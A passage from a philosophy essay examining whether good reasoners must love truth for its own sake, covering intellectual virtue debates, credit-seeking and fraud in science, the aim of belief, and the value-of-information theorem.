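A love of truth can also be limited to one subject. Dolin (2022), in *Epistemic Idolatry and Intellectual Vice*, discusses Martin Arrowsmith, the bacteriologist in a novel by Sinclair Lewis. Arrowsmith is so absorbed in his research that he is surprised to find it is spring, and America's entry into the First World War leaves him a little dazed. He also fails to notice when he has hurt the people closest to him. Dolin calls this fault epistemic idolatry, because Arrowsmith gives one branch of knowledge the devotion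 that belongs to truth as a whole, by which Dolin means a deep and comprehensive grasp of everything significant. With a better-ordered love of truth, Arrowsmith would also have paid attention to the war and to his wife's feelings.

That is probably the best answer a responsibilist can give, but it weakens the argument from scope. If a love of truth can be narrow or broad, only a broad one explains broad fair-mindedness, and a broad enough practical goal would explain it too. The mayor can still plan a city's drains very well even though she will neglect questions that don't bear on her aims, just as the investor never reopens the question of who wrote Shakespeare's plays.

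### Students, surveyors and Nobel Prizes

Robert Roberts and Jay Wood bluntly claim that "where intrinsic motivation is low, performance quality will also be low". They allow that a person of the highest virtue may want knowledge for what it brings, as long as she also wants it for its own sake. In *Bad Judgement*, Crerar (2018) interprets them as saying that rewards such as money or a good career cannot make a person's intellectual habits reliable, lasting and flexible enough.

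Crerar begins his answer with a student who works hard because she is determined to get good grades, and a surveyor who puts great effort into her inquiries because she wants to succeed at her job. Neither loves truth for its own sake. Roberts and Wood are right to worry about the student if she would cheat in her exams given the chance. But Crerar has in mind a student who thinks that being a good student includes learning the subject, so cheating would not give her what she wants, even if nobody ever found out. Similarly, the surveyor would not count a botched survey as a success. Crerar suspects that this kind of commitment to truth is far more common than the love of truth that responsibilists usually describe. It will be strong enough to support good habits in some people and not in others, but love of truth also varies in strength from person to person.

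A responsibilist might reply that this student is no counterexample, because she values knowledge as part of something she values for its own sake, and so values knowledge for its own sake too. The reply has some force, since the line between a means and a part is not always sharp. But her concern for knowledge would disappear if she stopped wanting to be a good student, and it need not extend beyond her course. If that counts as loving truth, the requirement is much weaker, and many people with ordinary ambitions already meet it.

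Crerar also discusses Casey Swank's imaginary character Goldie, who has concluded that nobody can tell which methods lead to truth. She doesn't pursue truth, because she sees no point in pursuing something she can only hope for, yet she is as open-minded and as aware of her fallibility as any model thinker. Crerar suggests that her idea of truth is too strict, perhaps requiring absolute certainty, and that she instead pursues beliefs that are "good enough". She chooses her methods for the features that make them lead to truth, though she doesn't realize they do, so Crerar concludes that truth motivates her after all. But her behaviour is equally consistent with wanting beliefs good enough to act on.

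People with worse ambitions are harder cases for Crerar. James Watson and Francis Crick wanted a Nobel Prize, among other things, when they worked out the structure of DNA. Roberts and Wood report that this ambition led them to avoid useful cooperation and to delay publishing findings to disadvantage their rivals. Those are failures of performance, and they do seem to come from the motive. But they mostly hurt other scientists, and it is less obvious that they made Watson and Crick's own beliefs less accurate. Crerar thinks someone could be selfishly bent on fame and still be as committed to getting things right as his surveyor is. He extends this even to the Brain, a cartoon mouse who tries to take over the world in every episode, and says only moral squeamishness would make us refuse to call such a character intellectually virtuous.

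The best reply to Crerar comes from one of his own footnotes. He thinks it unlikely that someone who lacked the virtuous person's ends could act as she does in every respect, because experience would have shaped them differently. This is plausible, since a person who loves truth minds every mistake she discovers and may learn from each, whereas a person who works for money minds only the mistakes that cost her money. After twenty years, their judgement could be quite different.

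How much the love of truth helps people learn will depend on how often their mistakes go unpunished. A surveyor whose errors make buildings crack will learn from nearly all of them, while someone who writes reports that nobody reads will learn from very few unless she cares about being right anyway. The love of truth should therefore matter most where people get little feedback, which would be a good reason to hire people who love truth for such jobs. But this concerns how human beings usually learn, which psychologists can study by comparing people with different motives. It doesn't show that a reasoner with some other motive for attending to its mistakes would learn less from them.

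### What the motive is worth

Someone who listens to his opponents only to look enlightened to his colleagues does the right thing for a poor reason, and most people would admire him less if they knew his motive. Crerar agrees that a concern for truth is part of what we admire in good thinkers, and he is drawn to the idea that it is best to love truth for its own sake. But he asks what a theory of intellectual virtue is for. Philosophers who want to describe an ideal can set the standard as high as the life of Socrates, but a theory meant to make sense of the good thinkers people actually meet is too narrow if it excludes the hard-working student and the conscientious surveyor.

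Ahlstrom-Vij thinks that the motive is worth nothing unless it makes a person more reliable, and tells another story about Sandy to support this. Sandy wants knowledge so badly that she keeps devising strategies for getting it, which lead her further into error, like a tennis player who serves worse the more she wants an ace. She would be highly reliable if she relaxed and went with her gut. If Sandy learned this and said she didn't mind, because at least she is motivated to know things, her answer would make no sense, whereas people who have given up their autonomy for a happy life can sensibly say that at least they are happy. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that the motive has no value of its own, because if it did, it could make up for Sandy's ignorance.

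But a love can be valuable without consoling the person who has it. A father who learns that his anxious affection is making his daughter ill can't say that he doesn't mind because at least he loves her, since not minding would suggest that he didn't. That doesn't show that a father's love is worthless. Ahlstrom-Vij also argues, from outside Sandy's point of view, that if we could give her either the knowledge or the motive, we should give her the knowledge. That is true, but it may show only that knowledge is worth more. He answers that a strong enough motive should then outweigh the knowledge, and that it never does, even in a woman whose extraordinary zeal would make her a Nobel Prize candidate if it didn't lead her astray. This assumes that enough of a lesser good always makes up for the lack of a greater one, which a responsibilist can deny.

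Neither side seems to win the argument about value, but that matters little for the question of capability. Sandy's case is more useful as a warning about performance because, like Montmarquet's enthusiast, she wants knowledge so much that she thinks worse.

### Bad thinkers who care about truth

Virtue epistemologists have often treated intellectual vice as the mirror image of virtue, so that if good thinkers love truth, bad thinkers must either want something opposed to it, such as comfortable beliefs, or not want it enough. Crerar (2017), in *Motivational approaches to intellectual vice*, rejects both accounts. Against the first, he describes Oblomov, the young nobleman in Ivan Goncharov's novel, who spends much of the book in bed and at one point can't decide what to think about first. Oblomov doesn't want to be ignorant, but he doesn't care about avoiding ignorance either.

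People who care about the truth can also think badly. Roberts and Wood describe Galileo as so arrogant that he disregarded the work of scientists who disagreed with him, although it could have improved his own. Crerar imagines a politician named Dave, who went to the best schools and sincerely wants to know how much harm a policy will do. Dave consults only highly educated people who argue without passion, because he grew up believing that such people are the ones who know. As a result, he discounts the fears of the marginalized group that the policy will hurt. On these accounts, Galileo and Dave ignore good evidence because they want the truth and are wrong about who has it.

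Quassim Cassam, who judges intellectual vices by their effects on inquiry, has a similar character, Oliver, a conspiracy theorist who wants the truth but is so gullible that he keeps falling for what he reads on the internet. Crerar isn't sure that Oliver has a vice, because Oliver may just be unable to tell good sources from bad ones. This doesn't matter for capability, since Oliver gets things wrong either way.

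In *Epistemic Vice and Motivation*, Tanesini (2018) argues that intellectual vice requires bad motives. She thinks the stories about Oblomov and Galileo leave such motives out. In her view, Oblomov hates intellectual effort and arranges his mental life to avoid it, which is more than indifference. She compares Galileo with an imagined scientist, Copernicus, who also believes he is superior to the people around him and so gives their views too little credit, but who has made an honest mistake. She argues that Copernicus is misguided rather than arrogant because, unlike Galileo, he isn't trying to preserve his sense of superiority by putting other people down.

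Galileo might never mention this motive. If someone asked why he had ignored a critic, he might say that the critic was a fool, and he might believe it. Tanesini distinguishes the reasons a person thinks he acts for from the reasons that explain his actions, and she counts both as involving motives. Her own conspiracy theorist, Olivia, wants to believe a conspiracy theory only if it is true. But Olivia also wants it to be true, and this wish guides her research, so she never looks very hard for evidence against her favourite theories.

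This is a convincing account of Olivia, and it may be the right account of what is vicious in Galileo. But if Copernicus dismisses the same critics, he misses the same corrections, and his science suffers just as much, though he has no bad motive. Tanesini also attributes Galileo's bad thinking to vanity and Oblomov's to hatred of effort, and an agent could be free of both without loving truth.

Caring about truth is evidently not enough to make someone a good thinker. It might still be necessary, and in 2017 Crerar accepted that it was necessary for virtue. He explained the difference between virtue and vice by the standards people use for praise and blame. We don't praise a man for giving to charity if he did it only to benefit himself, but we may blame a man who takes a collection box because he carelessly failed to notice what it was. This sensibly explains why praise depends on motive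 and blame often doesn't. However, the donor's selfish motive doesn't make his money any less useful to the charity.

### Scientists who work for credit

Science is a good place to look for capable inquiry driven by motives other than love of truth. Scientists' peers reward them with prizes, citations and promotion, and most of this credit goes to whoever reaches a result first. Several philosophers, including David Hull, have argued that competition for credit produces knowledge whether or not scientists value knowledge for its own sake, much as a market can feed a city even if every baker works for money.

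Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, showed with a mathematical model how this could work. He starts from the worry that a group may search badly even though each member reasons well. Eighteenth-century chemists disagreed about whether burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher imagines that an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier in 1787 reduces the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all abandon the theory at once, even though it is still almost as likely to be true as its rival. A community that wanted to find the right theory would do better to keep some people working on each.

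Suppose that ten researchers want to discover the structure of a molecule. They have two methods, which succeed or fail independently. The first has a 0.6 chance of success if anyone tries it, and the second has a 0.3 chance. If all ten choose the likelier method, the group succeeds with probability 0.6. If at least one person tries each, the group fails only when both methods fail, so its chance of success is

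1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72.

Suppose each successful method earns a prize, split equally among the people who used it. If all ten use the first method, each expects 0.06 of a prize, while one person who switched to the second would expect 0.3. People therefore switch until seven are using the first method and three are using the second. Each of the seven then expects about 0.086 of a prize (0.6/7), and each of the three expects 0.1 (0.3/3). Anyone who then switched methods would expect only 0.075 (0.3/4 or 0.6/8), so nobody gains by moving. The group has a 0.72 chance of finding the structure, even though every member wants only the prize.

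In this simple example, one person on the second method would have done the group as much good as three. Kitcher's own model is more realistic because a method's chance of success rises with the number of people working on it. He finds that when extra workers raise that chance quickly, prize-seekers settle close to a split in which the first method gets p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of the workers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances of success with unlimited workers. If p₁ and p₂ are nearly equal, this split gives the community almost as good a chance of success as the best possible division of labour.

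Prize-seekers can also get stuck in a worse arrangement. Suppose the second method has no chance unless at least three people work on it, and all ten start on the first. Anyone who switches alone gives up 0.06 of a prize for nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move three people at once. Each of them then goes from 0.06 of a prize to 0.1, and the group reaches the better arrangement. He remarks that a little local autocracy may make science more flexible.

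Lovers of truth would not necessarily have done worse. The high-minded scientists in Kitcher's story fail because each of them picks the method with the best prospects and ignores what everyone else is doing, and loving truth doesn't require that. Kitcher distinguishes scientists who want to have true beliefs themselves from those who want their community to have them, and he says the second kind would be willing to work on ideas they thought inferior if this helped the community. In the example, a researcher who cares what the group learns will see that nine people can do as much with the first method as ten. By leaving, she raises the group's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.72.

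If the group publishes its results, even a researcher who wants only to know the structure herself has the same reason to leave the first method, because she can read the answer in a journal whoever finds it. She can work on the second method while still thinking the first is more likely to succeed. By contrast, someone who wants to be among the discoverers, and hasn't considered how many others will be too, would stay with the first method. Kitcher's model therefore gives no general reason to prefer prize-seekers to lovers of truth, but it does show that a group can divide up a search well even when none of its members values the answer for its own sake.

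### Who checks the answers

The model also assumes, as Kitcher says in passing, that people can recognize whether an answer is correct. If they can't, the prize may go to someone who made the answer up. Suppose one of the seven researchers on the first method could invent a result and collect a whole prize if nobody exposed it. Honest work brings her about 0.086 of a prize on average. If she loses only the prize when she is exposed, she does better by cheating unless checkers catch more than about 91 per cent of invented results. Punishing cheats who are caught would lower that figure, but somebody would still have to check the results.

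Uygun Tunc and Pritchard, in *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?*, argue that scientists who want only credit often have little reason to review papers carefully or share their data. Careful review filters out bad research but is rarely in the reviewer's interest, and sharing data makes it easier for others to find mistakes. They point to the credibility crisis, in which many published findings failed to replicate, as evidence that the pursuit of credit can go badly wrong. Scientists had used poor methods or reported results selectively, and the rewards for novelty and speed encouraged this. Competition for citations was supposed to correct errors, because scientists want to build on reliable work, but citations do not distinguish studies that replicated from studies that didn't.

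On their account, motive makes little difference when a field has sound methods and plenty of money. A scientist who mainly wants prestige but also cares about truth will then do as good work as a colleague who puts truth first. When standards fall, the prestige-seeker will keep using whatever methods journals accept, while the colleague will look for better ones or suspend judgement until they exist. A scientist who cares only about credit may start to cheat as soon as cheating would bring more of it.

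A defender of the market comparison can answer, as K. Brad Wray has, that science needs people who care about truth only to design its institutions, since credit-seekers can then produce knowledge by following the rules. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard reply that someone must also maintain and reform the rules, so a successful science must always include a significant proportion of scientists who are virtuous in their sense.

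They are right that somebody has to care whether results are true, but it is less clear that anybody has to care about this for its own sake. By their own description, even the best kind of scientist may ultimately want credit, provided she seeks it through knowledge and never lets it affect her choice of method or her reading of the results. She is much like Crerar's surveyor, and a field full of such people could maintain its standards even if none of them loved truth in the responsibilist's sense.

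More love of truth might not even reduce fraud. In *On fraud*, Bright (2016) models scientists who each investigate a question, see the result privately and then publish an answer. The community adopts an answer by something like a vote. In this model, a scientist commits fraud if she publishes a different answer from the one her investigation gave. Suppose her data show that a higher minimum wage increases unemployment, but she distrusts the data and thinks the opposite is true. She expects her paper to decide what the field believes. If she wants her colleagues to believe the truth, she has a reason to misreport what she found. A scientist who wants only credit could get it for either answer, so a small risk of punishment is enough to keep him honest.

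Bright shows that the outcome depends on how much scientists trust their own work. If they are very confident in their experiments, those who want the truth to spread have much less reason to lie, and giving credit-seekers a concern for truth may reduce fraud. The truth-lovers in the model also want other people to believe the truth. Someone who only wanted to know the truth herself would have no reason to tell this kind of noble lie, but she wouldn't have much reason to review other people's papers either.

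People with a practical stake in the answer can do some of the checking. A drug company has a strong reason to repeat a published experiment before investing in a compound, because it would lose money if the compound didn't work. But if the company can't reproduce the result, it has little reason to tell its competitors, and other scientists may go on relying on the original result for years.

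## Whether having beliefs at all commits a reasoner to truth

A scientist who publishes an invented result still knows what her experiment showed, and she needs to know it in order to hide it. She may want only credit, yet her beliefs still follow the evidence. Several philosophers think this is because belief by its nature aims at truth. If they are right, any reasoner with beliefs is already committed to truth, and responsibilists might not have to show that a special motive improves people's thinking.

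The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* traces the slogan "belief aims at truth" to a 1973 essay by Bernard Williams, who used it to sum up several features of belief, such as that people assess beliefs as true or false. He also argued there that nobody can believe something simply by deciding to. If a millionaire offers you a thousand pounds to believe that the number of stars in the galaxy is even, you can say that it is and bet accordingly, but you can't form the belief just because you want the money.

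Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, tries to explain what this aim is. He starts from an attitude broader than belief, which he calls acceptance: regarding a proposition as true. To desire something, by contrast, is to regard it as something to bring about. People accept propositions for different purposes. A lawyer may assume that her client was in Paris to see what would follow. A novelist may imagine it for pleasure. The client's mother believes it, which on Velleman's account means that she accepts it with the aim of accepting it if and only if it is true.

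Velleman borrows an example from Williams to show that whether a thought is mistaken depends on its aim. Two men imagine assassinating the Prime Minister, and both picture Lord Salisbury as the victim. One wrongly thinks that Salisbury is Prime Minister, while the other knows that he isn't but has chosen to imagine him as Prime Minister. Their mental images may be exactly alike, but only the first man has made a mistake, because only he was trying to get right who the Prime Minister is.

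Peter Railton, in a 1997 paper on hypothetical and non-hypothetical reasoning, holds that having beliefs at all requires some accountability to truth. On his view, someone who says that he accepts whatever suits his fancy, without any commitment to its being true, has no beliefs about those matters, rather than unusual ones. He also can't extend this policy to everything without seriously impairing his ability to work out what to do, since that requires beliefs about his situation.

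### A mechanism, a standard and a value

The slogan that belief aims at truth may describe a mechanism that keeps beliefs in line with the facts, a standard by which people judge beliefs, or something that the believer values. Your body has a mechanism that keeps its temperature near 37 degrees, whether or not you know what temperature is. A barometer reading meets a standard if it matches the air pressure, even though a barometer can't value accuracy. When responsibilists say that good thinkers love truth, they are talking about what a person values, and the slogan has not yet been shown to be about that.

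Velleman's account most clearly supports the claim about a mechanism. He says a belief can aim at truth even if the believer does not. The aim may belong to perception and memory, so that truth is the aim of acceptance "by our cognitive faculties rather than ourselves". He says a person can be indifferent to whether her beliefs are true. She can even try to give herself a belief regardless of its truth, although he thinks she must then keep this project separate from the part of her mind that weighs evidence.

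Suppose a widower wants to keep believing that his marriage was happy, so he never opens a box of his wife's letters. He expects that if he read something damning, he would believe it. He values the comfortable belief, but his beliefs follow evidence well enough that he has to avoid the letters to keep it.

The mechanism also can't be very strict. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, point out that wishful thinking sometimes influences what people believe. Many ordinary beliefs would not qualify as beliefs if they had to be driven entirely by evidence, so Shah and Velleman require only that a belief respond to evidence to some extent. The beliefs of Cassam's gullible conspiracy theorist meet this requirement, as do nearly everyone else's. An aim that good and bad thinkers share can't explain why some of them think better, and it is hardly what responsibilists mean when they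 praise the love of truth.

A capable reasoner needs a stricter mechanism than this, but the reasons for having one may be practical. Consider an animal that can jump away from things that look like snakes. If ignoring a real snake costs it 100 units of whatever it needs to survive, and jumping at a stick costs 1, it should jump whenever the probability p of a snake satisfies

100p > 1 − p,

which means whenever p is above about 1 per cent. An animal with only a single inner alarm, which makes it jump, will do best if most of its alarms are false. A more sophisticated animal could believe that there is a 2 per cent chance of a snake and jump anyway. It would then have an accurate estimate that it could also use for other decisions, such as where to build a nest. The more decisions depend on the same belief, the less it pays to distort the belief to suit one of them. This gives a general reasoner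 a good reason to keep its beliefs accurate, and the reason would hold for an animal that valued only its survival.

Shah and Velleman are mainly interested in the standard. They begin with an example of deliberation. If the president says that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction and you ask yourself whether to believe it, you can answer only by asking whether Iraq is harbouring them. They call this transparency, because the question of what to believe immediately becomes a question about the world. Assumptions are different, since you can decide to assume something for the sake of argument without settling whether it is true.

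They argue that the mechanism can't explain transparency. In practice, evidence only partly controls belief, since hopes and fears also influence it. But someone deliberating about whether to believe something considers only whether it is true, not whether believing it would be pleasant or profitable. They conclude that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Anyone who asks whether to believe something is already applying that standard.

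Velleman had earlier tried to derive the standard for belief from the mechanism that regulates it, but gave this up after Shah objected that how an attitude is regulated need not determine how it ought to turn out. The objection seems right. If a school caretaker keeps the hall clock five minutes fast so that children get to class on time, he regulates it for punctuality, but the clock still shows the wrong time.

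Accepting that a belief is correct only if it is true does not commit a reasoner to valuing truth either. The investor who keeps a comfortable belief about her ancestors can agree that it is incorrect if they were horse thieves, but not care enough to find out. If she did ask herself whether they were horse thieves, she would have to look for the true answer, but like Sosa's gambler, she need not want it for its own sake.

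Velleman's own comparison with chess supports the same point. A reason to sacrifice a pawn applies to anyone playing chess, because the sacrifice serves the object of the game. A player may privately hope to lose, perhaps to spare a child's feelings, but he must still pursue checkmate in some fashion to count as playing. Velleman thinks that signs that something is true are likewise reasons for anyone forming beliefs about it. But plenty of people play chess for prize money or to please a grandchild, and they need not value checkmate for its own sake. Similarly, even if having beliefs involves aiming at truth, a reasoner may pursue truth only for the sake of something else.

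### The film's ending

Epistemic instrumentalists reject the idea, which has seemed right so far, that evidence gives people reasons whatever they want. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper describe the view in *Instrumental reasons for belief*. You have an epistemic reason to believe something insofar as believing it serves certain epistemic goals, such as believing what is true and avoiding what is false. You then have a reason to follow the evidence if you have those goals, just as you have a reason to follow a recipe if you want the cake. The theory is attractive partly because it needs no special rules of thought that bind people regardless of their aims. It also suits Bostrom's definition of intelligence, since it makes reasoning well about evidence one more way of fitting means to ends.

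On a simple version of instrumentalism, someone with no interest in truth has no reason to follow evidence. This gives responsibilists less support than it might seem to, because an instrumental interest in truth is enough. A geologist who works for a fee therefore has a reason to believe what her samples indicate.

Thomas Kelly argued against the view in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). He imagines someone who doesn't want to know how a film ends before she sees it. If somebody tells her the ending anyway, she has a strong reason to believe it, even though having a true belief about it serves none of her goals and frustrates one. Kelly makes a similar point using questions that don't interest people. He doesn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, but if he came across good evidence that Russell was, he would have a reason to believe it. Reasons of this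 kind don't seem to depend on a person's goals.

An instrumentalist could answer that everyone has a general goal of believing whatever is true, including truths about film endings and Russell's hands. But it is hard to find anyone who has this goal. Sosa had no interest in the numbers in his telephone book, and the film-goer wants to avoid learning the ending.

Adam Leite suggested a better defence in a 2007 reply to Kelly. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains that Leite separates what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. A road map shows the way to Leeds whether or not you want to go there, but you have a reason to take that road only if you do. In the same way, the friend's remark supports a conclusion about the ending whatever the film-goer wants. An instrumentalist can accept this and still say that the film-goer has a reason to believe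 the conclusion only if she has a suitable goal. The drawback is that if she had no such goal and somehow managed not to believe her friend, she would be ignoring good evidence without ignoring any reason, which sounds odd.

Other instrumentalists look for a goal that the film-goer does have. People can't tell in advance which facts they will need, so a general habit of believing what the evidence supports serves almost any set of practical goals, even if it sometimes spoils a film. Kelly could reply that this gives her a reason to have the habit but not a reason to believe a particular claim about this film. Another proposal ties epistemic reasons to the aims of the groups a person belongs to. The film-goer's neighbours rely on one another for information, so her reason to believe what she hears doesn't depend on her own goals. This proposal may have the awkward implication, though, that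 a castaway who no longer belongs to any group has no reason to believe what the evidence supports.

None of these replies clearly succeeds, and Kelly may well be right that evidence gives people reasons that don't depend on their goals. But his conclusion is about reasons, which count in favour of a belief, whereas a love of truth is a motive, something in a person that moves her. Nothing in the story suggests that love of truth moves the film-goer. She wants to be ignorant, and she believes her friend anyway, probably immediately. If anything, the example shows that people can form accurate beliefs without wanting them, at least when the evidence is easy to understand.

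A person's goals can affect whether she stays in the room to hear how a film ends, but once she hears the ending, she will grasp it whatever her goals are. Goals can also matter when the evidence is harder to follow. An auditor with three thousand pages of invoices won't discover a fraud unless something keeps her reading. So even if people need no motive to believe plain evidence, they need one to gather evidence and work through it. That motive need not be epistemic. A theorem about free information implies that, under certain conditions, agents with all sorts of goals will expect to do at least as well by learning more.

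### Knowing what you are doing

Velleman extends his account from belief to action, where his claim would give responsibilists more of what they need. He wants to settle whether people's reasons for acting depend on what they want. If they do, someone who doesn't care about morality may have no reason to be moral. If they don't, philosophers must explain why that person is irrational not to care. Velleman tries to avoid this choice by proposing that all reasons for acting appeal to a single aim, and that nothing counts as an agent without it. Reasons would then depend on an inclination, but one that every agent has.

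Velleman thinks that all full actions share a further aim, beyond particular goals such as getting a sandwich or overthrowing a government. He supports this with two cases. In the first, a small child accidentally knocks a glass off the table, and your hand shoots out to catch it before you have fully realized that it is falling. In the second, an older child picks up a glass, smirks and calls, "Here, catch!" Both times your movement has the goal of saving the glass, but only the second time is it fully your action. So having a goal isn't enough for full action, and Velleman thinks the reflex lacks the further aim.

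Velleman proposes that action aims at a form of self-knowledge. He rejects the traditional view that every action aims at the good, because it is either empty, if "good" just means whatever the agent is after, or too generous to people, who can knowingly pursue bad ends. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he explains that an agent wants to know what he is doing at any given time, and achieves this mainly by knowing what he is about to do. For example, you think that you are going to the kitchen to make tea, and you go partly because you now expect to. If you arrive and can't remember why you came, you will probably stop until it comes back to you. In its fuller form, the aim also includes understanding your own behaviour.

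If Velleman is correct, all practical reasoning has an epistemic aim. Bostrom's mind that cares only about counting sand would also have to want to understand itself, at least if it acts in Velleman's full sense. This would be a stronger result than anything that follows from the nature of belief, because Velleman describes self-knowledge as something the agent wants.

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) contains the best-known objection. Enoch imagines someone who is told that he can't count as an agent unless he has a certain aim. The person replies that he is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the aim, and asks why he should care that philosophers won't call his movements actions. Enoch argues that facts about what agency involves give the person no reason to adopt its aims unless he already has a reason to be an agent.

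Defenders of Velleman's approach often reply that agency is inescapable. Someone who asks why he should be an agent is asking for reasons, which is something agents do, so he can't raise the question from outside agency. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because a person might be unable to stop playing chess and still wonder whether he had any reason to win. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have considerably overestimated the force of Enoch's objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

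That debate is about authority, and its outcome wouldn't settle whether a capable reasoner must want to understand itself. Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent, an objection that works even if every agent has the aim. He doesn't have to show that a shmagent could plan a journey or run a company, so his shmagent is not yet an example of a capable reasoner without Velleman's aim.

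Still, it is easy to see how there could be one. Anything that makes long plans has to predict its own behaviour. The sand-counter can't decide which beach to start on tomorrow unless it knows where it will stop tonight, and if it loses track of what it is doing, it may count the same beach twice. It therefore has excellent reasons to know what it is doing, all of which come from its goal of counting sand. Velleman could reply that its movements would then be more like your hand shooting out to catch the glass than like real actions. Perhaps they would, but a long and well-planned series of such movements would still get the sand counted, whether or not we called them actions.

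Velleman may be right about human beings, who do seem uncomfortable when they can't make sense of themselves. But the aim he describes is narrow. A man with simple habits can know what he is doing all day and have no curiosity about anything else. He can even get this knowledge by doing whatever he expected to do, but he can't learn geology that way.

### Respect for truth

In *Responsibilism within Reason*, Kurt Sylvan (2020) agrees with responsibilists that good believing involves an attitude to truth, but he thinks the attitude should be respect rather than love. He is responding partly to Sosa, who remarks that hedge fund managers, waste disposal engineers and their receptionists can learn a great deal in a working day while wanting the relevant truths only for their usefulness. Sosa also gives the example of an assassin who wants to know where his victim is so that he can kill him. The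 assassin can still know this, and knowing it is better as a piece of thinking than a lucky guess.

Sosa concludes that such people need neither love of truth nor respect for it. Sylvan answers with Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for something. Recognition respect is giving something the weight it ought to have when you deliberate. A tennis player who thinks the umpire is a fool but still plays by his decisions shows recognition respect without esteem. Fund managers who adjust their beliefs to the evidence show recognition respect for truth, even if they never think about its value. They might even wish they didn't have to follow the evidence.

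Sylvan divides respect for truth into heedfulness and conscientiousness. A heedful person believes what her evidence supports, and does so because she is sensitive to evidence of that kind. A conscientious person believes what she thinks her evidence supports. Someone who sincerely thinks that horoscopes are good evidence about next week's weather, and believes their forecasts, is conscientious without being heedful. Of the two, Sylvan requires heedfulness for a justified belief. He doesn't require open-mindedness or intellectual courage, and he doubts that they always contribute to good believing, which is unusual for a responsibilist.

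In *An Epistemic Non-Consequentialism*, Sylvan also denies that respecting truth amounts to getting as much of it as possible. He compares the value of truth with the value of persons. If people are valuable, it doesn't follow that everyone has a basic duty to produce more of them by having babies. The value of persons calls first for respect, and any duty to promote it is secondary and limited by that respect. In *Truth Monism Without Teleology*, he likewise locates the basic epistemic value in the standard of truth, not in the state of believing something true.

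The opposing view, epistemic consequentialism, says that beliefs are justified because of some connection with achieving epistemic goods. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects that this approach often permits implausible trade-offs. If a sect opened its library only to people who sincerely believed that the earth is hollow, a historian could acquire the belief from a hypnotist and learn a thousand truths in return for one falsehood. A consequentialist who judged each belief by its results would have to call her belief justified, even though her evidence is plainly against it. Sylvan accepts that consequentialists can avoid such verdicts by judging beliefs indirectly, for instance by whether they come from generally reliable processes, but objects that they give the wrong explanation of why following the evidence matters.

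Respect gives the better account of what is wrong with the historian's belief. But a highly capable reasoner might not refuse the bargain. After a year in the library, the historian might have more accurate beliefs overall and make better plans than a colleague who stayed outside. She would be taking a risk, since a belief in a hollow earth is hard to isolate from her other beliefs. She might have to reject what she knew about earthquakes, and then distrust the scientists who told her about them. But this practical reason for caution would apply equally to someone with no particular respect for truth.

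Sylvan's view is probably the most plausible version of the claim that good reasoners must have some attitude to truth, because it requires so little of their motives. He says that respect for truth is not a desire, although he is willing to call it a kind of motivation. An assassin has it when he works out from the evidence where his victim is. Respect governs what a person concludes from her evidence but doesn't by itself lead her to look for more, so someone could respect truth all her life and hardly ever look anything up.

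## How curiosity can arise from any other goal

A farmer who cares only about her income still has a reason to read the weather forecast before she plants, because she expects it to help her plant better. A theorem extends this reason to almost any goal. Under certain conditions, an agent that looks at free information before choosing can expect to do at least as well, by its own standards, as it would by choosing straight away.

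The theorem answers a puzzle whose history Torsell (2024) traces in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Suppose you are considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact plus many others. If probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, as some philosophers thought, both probabilities are correct, yet everybody would rather base their bet on the second.

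The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known answer in 1967. Leonard Savage had already proved the result in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in an unpublished note that Brian Skyrms found in 1986. The logician Janina Hosiasson published the first version in 1931. She asked why we prefer probabilities "relative to many data", and few people noticed that her paper contained Good's main idea.

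### The proof

The theorem is about agents that maximize expected utility. Such an agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, that represents how much the agent wants it. The agent rates each option by the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, and picks the option with the highest rating. The utilities can express any goal, including making paperclips.

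Suppose the agent has to pick from a fixed list of options. Before picking, it can make a free observation, which will have exactly one of several results. After seeing a result e, it will conditionalize on e, which means its new probability for any claim will be the probability it previously gave that claim assuming e. The proof has four steps.

1. Let b be the option that the agent would pick without looking, and EU(b) its expected utility.
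2. If the agent looks and sees e, it can still pick b, which now has expected utility EU(b | e). It will pick something else only if that looks better. So whatever it picks is worth at least EU(b | e) by its new probabilities.
3. This is true for every result. The value of looking first, averaged over the results according to their probabilities P(e), is therefore at least the sum of P(e) × EU(b | e).
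4. That sum equals EU(b), because what an option is worth now is the average of what it would be worth after each possible result. So looking first is worth at least as much as picking now.

In symbols, where a ranges over the options:

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ EU(a).

The difference between the two sides is the value of the information. It is positive if some possible result would make another option better than b, and zero otherwise.

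In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants to maximize the country's total income after tax. If the government picks the best tax system for each state separately, it can't do worse than if it imposed one system everywhere, because it can still pick the same system for every state.

The theorem needs proving because true information can lead you to a worse choice. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines that you think sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so you plan to stay in. You then learn, correctly, that it is not raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so you go, find that it is windy and get 6 instead of 8. According to the theorem, the risk of being misled this way never outweighs the chance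 of being guided well, if you judge both by the probabilities you had before looking.

### Four forecasts

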